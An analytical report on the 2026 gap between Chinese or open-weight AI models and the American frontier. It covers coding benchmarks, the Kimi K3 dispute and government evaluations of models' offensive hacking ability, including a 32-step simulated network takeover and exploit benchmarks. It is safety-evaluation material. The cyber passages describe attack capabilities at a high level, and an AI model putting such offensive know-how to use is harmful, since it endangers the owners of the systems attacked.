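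METR's own results contradict the assumption of independence. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, one attempt completes 50% of the tasks and two complete 58%, rather than the 75% expected if attempts were independent, because repetition doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. Someone must also work out which attempt was right, which takes longer without existing tests.

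Even new measurements would be hard to convert into a precise lag, because the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) adds that only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time, while the rest rely on estimates. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. A 20% cut equals 1.3 months of progress if time horizons double about every four months, as scaling01 estimates for software, or 2.3 months at the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

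### Newer tests, from DeepSWE to FrontierCode 2.0

Results on the tests that replaced SWE-bench depend heavily on the kind of work:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench: improving small language models (mid-2026) | Claude Opus 4.8: 34.1% | GLM-5.2: 34.3% |
| AA-Briefcase: producing business documents (mid-2026) | Claude Fable 5: 1,587 | GLM-5.2: 1,266 |
| Agents on Rails: web programming (August 2026) | Claude Opus 5: 92% | Kimi K3: 90% |

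The figures for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The model was level with the frontier at one kind of agentic work and far behind at another. It beat Fable 5, which scored 30.7%, on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to train four language models to do better on seven tests. On AA-Briefcase, which uses Elo ratings, evaluators would prefer Fable 5's spreadsheets, presentations and memos to GLM-5.2's about 86% of the time, if the usual Elo formula applies.

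*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested models on Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites. Kimi K3 tied with Fable 5 at 90%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 84%. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 79%, so not every leading Chinese developer matched the top models.

DeepSWE separated models more clearly. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), a post on a programmers' forum, shows the June leaderboard, where Fable 5 scored 70% and GPT-5.5 scored 67% on 113 tasks. The margins of error are four and six points, so the two may be equal. The chart lists nine models, apparently from strongest to weakest, and GLM-5.2 is fifth, just after GPT-5.4. If that is the right order, GLM-5.2 at its release was more than 3.4 months behind the frontier on this test.

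By September the leading closed models had similar scores on FrontierCode 1.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came within 0.4 points of Fable 5 and cost 64% less, according to Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026). Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 scored below both, so nobody had beaten the June record in almost three months.

Cognition replaced that version with FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% on it, the highest in the comparison Anthropic published when it announced the model in November. Scores that low leave plenty of room to tell models apart, but the test is too new to show how long followers take to catch up. The same is true of the second version of FrontierSWE, from September. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks on which an agent may work for up to 20 hours each, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming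 language.

Chinese developers kept releasing strong coding models through the autumn. On 21 September the phone and car maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which became the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It scored 46, ahead of xAI's closed Grok 4.6 at 44 (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). Its score is lower than the 51 that GLM-5.2 had in June only because Artificial Analysis has since changed its scoring.

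In November Alibaba announced that Qwen4-Max had beaten Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in coding tests (EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026)). Fable 5.1 was then about two and a half months old, but it was not the strongest coding model available. Even if outside testers confirm the result, it would therefore not show that Alibaba was two and a half months behind the frontier in coding. The result also would not count as an open-weight catch-up, because Alibaba kept the weights private.

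### Why equal scores do not mean equal use

Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues write that their firm still prefers Fable 5 for everyday work. Their reasons are that Anthropic has better products around its model and that developers can train towards public tests by building practice tasks that closely resemble them.

Many coding benchmarks also make the job easier by letting the agent check its work. Latitude's *I added an open-weights model to my coding benchmark* describes 410 coding tasks run on five closed models. When the models could run a set of tests, all five fixed every bug and differed mainly in cost and speed. They differed in ability only on one bug that they had to diagnose without tests, which both GPT-5.6 models solved every time and the Claude models mostly failed to solve. One bug is weak evidence, but the result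 suggests that people who prefer Claude are not simply choosing the model that is best at the hardest problems.

Reliability over long runs may matter more to them. Suppose a task takes 88 steps, the average for Fable 5 on DeepSWE, and any mistake makes it fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 41% of such tasks, while one that gets 99.5% right will finish 64%. Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but a difference too small to see on short tasks can still determine whether a programmer has to supervise the work. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, calls Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight. His comment appears in a customer story on Anthropic's website, *Working at the frontier* (2026), so it is hardly independent.

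Token use affects both the bill and the waiting time. scaling01, who considers Kimi K3's coding comparable to that of the American frontier, notes that it needs more tokens to get there. The programming language Kotlin has its own leaderboard, which shows the cost of each solution. These are some of the results that Kotlin (2026) published on 20 November:

| Harness and model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Minutes per task |
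|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 | 1.42 million | 9.2 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 70.7% | $3.13 | 1.77 million | 6.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 | 0.58 million | 3.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 | 5.01 million | 9.2 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K3 | 66.7% | $1.75 | 3.66 million | 16.6 |

Kimi K3 solved slightly fewer tasks than Claude Sonnet 5.5, yet it used more than six times as many tokens, took over four times as long and cost eight times as much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used even more tokens than Kimi K3, but its price per token is so low that it was still by far the cheapest of the five. The harnesses also differ, so some of the inefficiency may come from OpenCode rather than the models.

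For many customers, that kind of saving outweighs the remaining difference in quality. Axios reported that in July 2026, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of AI systems. The ranking exaggerates their popularity, because a model that needs three times as many tokens for the same job counts three times as much. It also leaves out programmers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

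## The 2026 dispute over whether the gap had closed

Between May and August 2026, people who follow AI closely placed leading Chinese models a few weeks to eight months behind the American frontier. They were often judging different models, and when they judged the same one, their estimates depended on the tests they used.

### Eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April. A week later, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, on a level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. CAISI had run nine benchmarks in five fields:

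| Field and test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond, 285 hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software: PortBench, rewriting programs (unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles (unpublished) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
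| Mathematics: average of three competitions | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Estimated Elo | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

These Elo ratings come from a simpler version of the ECI's method, not from contests between models. This version gives each task a difficulty but no slope, and weights the five fields equally. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should have a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

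Three tests account for nearly all of V4 Pro's deficit against Opus 4.6. In a plain average that counts each field equally, Opus 4.6 leads by 7.7 points. Leaving out the two unpublished tests cuts the lead to 4.0 points, and leaving out the hacking test as well cuts it to 0.6. The hacking score is the least certain, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the rest.

The eight-month figure can still be right, because a model that is weak at hacking and unfamiliar puzzles is less capable overall. But a customer who cared only about science, mathematics and well-known coding tests would have seen hardly any difference between V4 Pro and a closed model eleven weeks older.

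CAISI contrasted its result with DeepSeek's published scores, which it interpreted as placing V4 Pro level with models about two months old. In its technical report, DeepSeek had estimated a longer lag of three to six months. The two organisations' estimates therefore differed by two to five months, rather than the six implied by CAISI's comparison.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably had a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening, whereas the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index showed it holding roughly steady. The two differ on the trend, but a steady gap can still be eight months long. Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, later gave V4 Pro an ECI of 149.2, a level the frontier had passed between OpenAI's o3-pro in June 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Interpolating between those two models gives a lag of 9.1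 months, slightly longer than CAISI's estimate.

A better objection is that V4 Pro was probably not the best Chinese model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and its ECI of 151.0 corresponds to a lag of 6.1 months. CAISI described V4 Pro only as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but concluded that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months, which was about two months too long by the ECI measure.

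### GLM-5.2 narrows the range

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it level with GPT-5.2, then six months old, while it scored level with GPT-5.4, then 3.4 months old, on the Artificial Analysis index. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought a case could be made for a lag of four to seven months. That estimate covered only the core tasks GLM-5.2 could do and did not account for missing features, weaker performance on unfamiliar work or the Mythos class of models.

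CAISI's two results do not reliably show that the gap narrowed from eight months to six. The second set of tests left out abstract reasoning, the field in which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the margins of error.

Press reports often gave the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, calculated that the Chinese shortfall fell from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The article attributes the change to GLM-5.2 reaching the top of a global ranking in agentic coding. Such a percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leaders' scores were rising. It also seems to have changed a lot because of one model's strength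 in a single ability.

### Kimi K3 and the "matter of weeks"

The dispute intensified sharply on 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat the seven-week-old Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, the one-week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and the five-week-old Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Twelve of the benchmarks tested agentic work, twelve vision, eight coding and only three knowledge and reasoning. According to scaling01, the list included no serious mathematics, did not measure how many tokens K3 needed, and could not show that K3 was the better model overall. Moonshot did not claim that it was, and acknowledged at launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

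K3 also did well in outside rankings. It came first in Arena's front-end code contest, where visitors vote on web pages the models built, and second on an index from Vals AI. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* treated this as the end of the American advantage, relying mainly on Arena's results. K3 had also beaten Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking while costing 40% less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8, but that K3 cost more on AA-Briefcase, which tests producing business documents.

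Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the conventional lag of six to eight months had shrunk to something close to "a matter of weeks", as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. This was a fair description on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 ranked between Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, and Fable 5, then five weeks old.

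Nathan Lambert gave a longer estimate in the newsletter Interconnects. He called K3 a true frontier model but thought it had narrowed the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. He judged this from the same rankings rather than calculating it.

In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that the lag was at least four months and most likely six, and criticised Axios for drawing a general conclusion from Arena. Moonshot had run every benchmark with K3 at maximum effort, which typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz also cited researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was about eight months behind. Greenblatt based this on how well the model did mathematics without writing out its reasoning, so good later training could hide the weakness in ordinary use.

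Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had tried K3 on agentic coding, compared it to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That implies a lag of 3.5 to 6.5 months. Ball works for a competitor, but in the same post he called K3 a very good model and said distillation could not explain away its performance.

### One and a half months or five

scaling01 calculated K3's lag on both of the main indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index the bracket was 1.2 to 1.6 months, with an interpolated value of 1.5. Fitted trend lines gave 2.9 months. On the ECI, using scaling01's own preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, the bracket was 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines gave 6.1.

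The obvious explanation is that K3 was unusually good at the agentic and coding tasks that dominate the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01's work allows a check on this, because it included a formula for predicting a model's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score. That score can't go above 100, so scaling01 first converted it to log odds:

log odds = ln(score / (100 − score))

This stretches the two ends of the scale, where each extra point is harder to gain. A straight line then fits the relationship between the two indexes with 37% less average error. For K3, the formula predicted an ECI of 158.3, with an 80% interval of 154.5 to 162.0.

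scaling01's preliminary ECI was nearly three points lower, which seemed to support the idea that the Artificial Analysis index flattered K3. But Epoch AI's official score for K3, in its September data, was 157.3. That is only a point below the prediction, so K3 did about as well on one index as its score on the other would suggest.

Part of the disagreement comes from the models K3 is compared with. Epoch's frontier in early 2026 includes GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, expensive versions of OpenAI's main models. No Pro version ranked above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Without the Pro versions, K3's official ECI is between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the bracket for its lag becomes 2.8 to 4.4 months.

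Much of the remaining difference depends on small margins. K3 scored one point more than Opus 4.8 and two more than GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but 0.4 points less than Opus 4.8 and 1.3 less than GPT-5.5 on the ECI. If K3 had scored 1.4 points higher on the ECI, the first main model above it would have been Fable 5, from June, and the lower end of the bracket would have dropped to 1.2 months, the same as on the Artificial Analysis index.

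The Pro versions belong in a comparison of what each country's developers can do, because customers could buy them, but a company choosing a model for routine work might reasonably ignore them.

With the Pro versions included, K3's official score puts the lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months, and interpolation gives 4.9. Measured against Epoch's fitted frontier line, the lag is 5.1 months. Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score, 154.7 to 159.7, corresponds to a lag of between 3.1 and 7.3 months on the same line. This range is rough because it ignores the uncertainty in the line, but it covers both Lambert's and Mowshowitz's estimates and excludes lags of a few weeks or eight months.

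### Tests that developers cannot see

Both indexes rely largely on tests whose questions are public. To examine how much this matters, the makers of the WeirdML benchmark split 17 benchmarks into nine public and eight private ones, then used their threshold method to measure the open-weight lag in each group.

Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. In both groups the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. The data ended before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the study can't show how far behind those models were.

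The sample is small, with about 110 threshold crossings, or six to seven per benchmark, spread over more than three years. One strong release can produce several crossings at once, so the crossings are not independent. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three from each group, had a single evaluator who tested every model in the same way. Developers had reported many of the older public scores themselves.

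The private tests also cover different subjects from the public ones. They include research mathematics, visual puzzles, trick questions, long stories and METR's software tasks, while the public tests include more school mathematics and multiple-choice exams. When the researchers grouped the tests by subject, reasoning had the longest lag, but all three reasoning tests were private. Open models might therefore do worse on the private tests because the questions are secret or because the tasks are harder, and this study can't separate the two explanations.

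Some of the private tests were also less private than others. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and developers of closed models could have seen ARC-AGI questions when their models were tested through the developers' own services. If this helped closed models, they would have crossed the thresholds too early, making the open-weight lag look longer than it was.

A large score gap on a private test can reflect a short lag. V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, 33 points below GPT-5.5, but by the study's threshold method it would have matched closed models from November 2025, only five months earlier. The leaders had improved very quickly on that test. The five-month figure is approximate because CAISI ran the test under different conditions from the official ones.

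### Three possible explanations

If Chinese developers had trained their models to do well on public tests, the models should do worse on tests the developers could not have prepared for. The results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports Artificial Analysis index scores of 51 for GLM-5.2 and 44 for V4 Pro, but GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on the unpublished PortBench.

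Kimi K3 fits it less well, because its results on private tests varied with the subject. AA-Briefcase is fully private, so K3 can't have memorised the answers. Artificial Analysis gave K3 a rating of 1,543 on that test, 727 points above Kimi K2.6 and second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. By the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's just 54% of the time, although K3 took nearly an hour per task. On FrontierMath, which is also mostly private, K3 was behind a seven-month-old model.

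V4 Pro's results on the hacking challenges also suggest that test secrecy doesn't fully explain its weaker scores. The challenges are public, but V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on them by 14 points, nearly as much as on the two unpublished tests. DeepSeek had not included the challenges in its own report, and developers may put less effort into abilities they don't advertise, which would lower scores on neglected public tests as well as private ones. Practice on tasks that closely resemble a test could also raise scores without anyone seeing the questions, so even a private test only partly protects against inflated scores.

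Evaluators could also have chosen tests that suited their conclusions. Moonshot had an obvious reason to feature K3's strengths, and 24 of its 35 benchmarks covered agentic work or vision. CAISI may have a political motive, but the evidence that it exaggerated the gap is weak. It committed to its tests in advance. Its next evaluation left out abstract reasoning, which had made V4 Pro look bad. The lags CAISI estimated for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were also shorter than those on Epoch's index.

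Two governments reached similar estimates of the gap in cyber. CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months old, and AISI found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind. CAISI's results still depend on the fields it selected, and K3 would have done better in an evaluation with more business documents and fewer hacking tasks.

The third possibility is that evaluators ran the open models badly. People with private tests often have another company host the model, as METR does. Errors in that company's set-up can make the model perform slightly worse, and the WeirdML researchers warned that this would lengthen the measured lag on private tests in particular.

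CAISI avoided the problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings. It reproduced some of their published scores, which is good evidence that it had installed the models correctly. But those scores were for short exam questions, so they are a weaker check on long agentic tasks, where the harness matters more.

Small details of the test set-up could decide whether a model appeared to match the frontier. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A drop of that size would have turned GLM-5.2's two-point lead over Opus 4.8 on the Stanford tournament problems into a clear loss. CAISI's set-up also held back American models. Its ARC-AGI-2 scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were about six points below the official ones, partly because CAISI averaged the results differently.

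Hosting errors therefore probably did not cause V4 Pro's eight-month lag. Training towards popular tests probably explains part of the difference between public and private results, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the private tests being harder.

### Different lags for different companies

Epoch's September scores make it possible to compare the models from the dispute on one scale. The ECI lags below are interpolated and run to each model's release:

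| Model | Released | ECI | Lag on the ECI | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 6.1 months | SemiAnalysis agentic tests: 4.8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 9.1 months | CAISI: 8 months; DeepSeek: 3–6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 7.4 months | CAISI: 6 months; Artificial Analysis index: 3.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.9 months | Mowshowitz: 6 months; Lambert: 3–5 months; Artificial Analysis index: 1.5 months; Fedasiuk: weeks |
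| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | 13 August | 155.2 | 7.9 months | |

Moonshot had cut its lag behind the frontier from about six months to five, but it had not caught up in general ability. It was within a few weeks of the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index and in some kinds of work, such as building web pages and preparing business documents, but not in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the most recent leading models.

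DeepSeek was still almost eight months behind in August, even though its updated model scored six points more than the April version. CAISI's estimate was therefore still about right for DeepSeek, though it had become much too long for Moonshot. Axios had used CAISI's April test of DeepSeek's V4 Pro to argue that Moonshot's K3 had collapsed an eight-month lead, but some of that apparent collapse reflected the difference between the two companies.

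Z.ai made another claim of parity within a month of K3's release. It said GLM-5.3 had closed the gap in coding and beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark, as Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported on 16 August.

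## Offensive cyber up to July 2026

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. The four-month figure comes from single hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a whole company network.

### Single tasks and whole networks

Many tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag challenges. The tester builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a short text, called the flag, behind that weakness. A model that reports the right text has broken in, and a program can check the answer.

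AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained problems that each test a specific skill, such as finding flaws in a program, attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks in the July study |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
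| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

Models have quickly progressed through these levels. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert task.

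A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", is the 32-step takeover of a company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. The network has about 20 machines in four separate parts, and the attacker starts with a foothold in one of them. The score is the average number of steps completed.

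A missing skill can lower a model's score much more on a range than on a set of separate tasks. A model that lacks one of 32 skills would lose about 3% on separate tasks. On a 32-step range, if it needs that skill at step 12 and can't find a way round, it scores 11 out of 32 however good it is at the rest.

### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, each of which looked like it might be the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. AISI gave each model five attempts at every narrow task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on the range, with up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI then looked for closed models with similar results and compared the release dates.

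| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | The Last Ones | none: below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 months or more |

V4 Pro's result on the range suggests a longer lag than AISI's headline of four to seven months. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4 Pro and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new, so the frontier had probably passed V4 Pro's level before Sonnet 4.5 came out.

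GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of narrow task. The expert-level result is weak evidence, because that level has only eight tasks and each one moves the score by 12.5 points. The token limit doesn't seem to have made the open models look closer to the closed ones than they are. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, both open models still matched the same closed models.

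AISI's internal tests found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged the frontier by six to ten months. The 2026 lags on narrow tasks are clearly shorter, at four and five months, but the lags on the cyber range are not. The evidence that followers were catching up in cyber therefore comes only from narrow tasks. AISI describes the 2025 tests as similar but gives no scores for them, so the size of the change is hard to check.

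The narrow-task result agrees with CAISI's, which used public tests and also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, seven points less than Opus 4.6 did in the spring, but each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could be chance.

The score gap was much larger against the newest closed models. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards partial credit for each stage of a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on it, while Claude Opus 4.8, released less than three weeks earlier, scored 38%.

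Estimates that cover longer periods show longer lags. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) fitted trend lines to the record scores on twelve security benchmarks since 2024 and found that open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier. This is an average over more than two years, so the lag in mid-2026 could have been shorter.

Lbath and colleagues also studied flaws that AI agents had found in real software. Around June 2025, a closed agent called XBOW became the first to work without human help and be right most of the time. Companies that pay for reports of security flaws judged 72% of its 886 assessed reports genuine. An agent running on the open-weight Kimi K2.5 reached the same standard in April 2026, when the Chrome team confirmed its findings. The lag was 9.9 months, or 7.8 to 15.9 if the earliest source at either end is ignored. This includes the time it took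 to build an agent around the open model and use it on real software, so it overstates how far behind the model itself was.

### How much cheaper the open models were

At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

For the narrow tasks, AISI compared costs only where both models succeeded every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, about two-fifths of the $15.17 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 Pro at $0.28. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

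For work that both models can do, these savings could let an attacker try many more targets for the same money. They help less with a long attack. One Opus run on the range costs as much as about 71 V4 Pro runs, but if V4 Pro gets stuck because it lacks a skill, most of the extra runs will stop at the same place.

### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured hacking ability in hours of human work, using the time-horizon method that METR developed for software tasks.

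*Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* grew out of a smaller study from June 2025. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledged that the earlier study gave each model only one attempt per task, relied heavily on AI estimates of human times, and took all its longer tasks from capture-the-flag competitions. For the new study, Peters and Jack Payne planned to give each model three to five attempts, pay a professional for time estimates, and add two sets of tasks built on real software flaws.

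The finished study has 291 tasks. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) describes the human times as estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals, so some tasks may not have been timed directly. The best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The frontier's horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

Lyptus found that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That equals the recent doubling time for task length, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could if they were on the trend. The two leading models were above it, so the actual difference in task length may have been larger. The estimate depends on a single open-weight model, but it falls within AISI's range of four to seven months.

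The horizon estimates are less reliable than the lag. The June 2025 study gave the best models a horizon of six minutes, about a thirtieth of the later figure. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a year of progress would multiply the horizon by only about four, so most of the increase must come from the new tasks, times and test conditions. A lag compares models within one study, so such changes affect both the lagging and the frontier models.

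Token budgets also have a large effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed it ten million tokens per task instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That increase equals about ten months of progress on the recent trend. An evaluator who gave a follower five times as many tokens as the leader could therefore erase a lag of several months. An attacker might give a cheap open model the same advantage, though it is uncertain whether GLM-5 would benefit as much as GPT-5.3 Codex did.

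### From months to capability

A follower's disadvantage depends on both the length of its lag and how fast the leaders improve. A six-month lag is a small handicap when the leaders hardly improve, as happened with chatbots after GPT-4.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses time horizons on the narrow tasks to estimate how fast the leaders are improving. AISI required 80% success, rather than the 50% Lyptus used, and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

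In February 2026 AISI estimated that the frontier's horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models emerged in late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, which suggests that the fast pace was not limited to AISI's own tests.

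If the leaders' horizon doubles every *d* months, then for a follower that is *L* months behind:

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(*L*/*d*)

With the length of tasks that models can do doubling every 4.7 months, the leader can do tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)) as a follower four months behind, and about 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind. If the leader can reliably do tasks that take an expert an hour, the first follower can do 33-minute tasks and the second can do 21-minute tasks.

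| Lag | How many times shorter the follower's horizon is | If the doubling time is 4.1 to 5.0 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (2026, lower figure) | 1.8 | 1.7–2.0 |
| 7 months (2026, higher figure) | 2.8 | 2.6–3.3 |
| 6 months (2025, lower figure) | 2.4 | 2.3–2.8 |
| 10 months (2025, higher figure) | 4.4 | 4.0–5.4 |

The seven-month row is only a rough guide, because that lag comes from the range while the doubling time comes from narrow tasks.

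The conversion also assumes that the leaders stayed on their trend, but in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose far above it. GLM-5.2, released in June, was therefore further behind the best closed models than the table implies. AISI's narrow tasks can't show how much further, because only six take eight hours or more and the two new models solved nearly all of those. The four-month lag doesn't have this problem, because AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from February, which the tasks could still distinguish.

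### Why complete attacks lag further behind

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the range with slightly fewer tokens than any other model AISI tested, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps.

The security company Irregular found the same weakness in its own tests. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was about as technically skilled as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short, well-defined problems, though less reliable. On scenarios with several dependent stages, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never finished a scenario, and the three closed models did better. GPT-5.2 was six months older than GLM-5.2, so the lag on these scenarios was more than six months, which agrees well with AISI's result.

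Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's main weakness is carrying out a long sequence of steps rather than hacking skill. According to Irregular's description of its scenario test, *CyScenarioBench*, a model can be good at each part of an attack and still fail at the whole. It may put the parts in the wrong order, mishandle a point where the attack could go several ways, or fail to recover from its own error. These problems don't arise when each task starts afresh.

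But the model could also have stalled after eleven steps because step 12 was too hard. Starting it at step 12, with the earlier steps already done, would help separate the two explanations. AISI did something similar on an earlier range by testing three stages in isolation. The 2025 models increasingly completed the easiest stage but usually failed the other two, so a lack of skill was at least part of the problem then. AISI has not reported such a test for GLM-5.2. The model's strong results on short tasks make Irregular's explanation more likely, but do not establish it.

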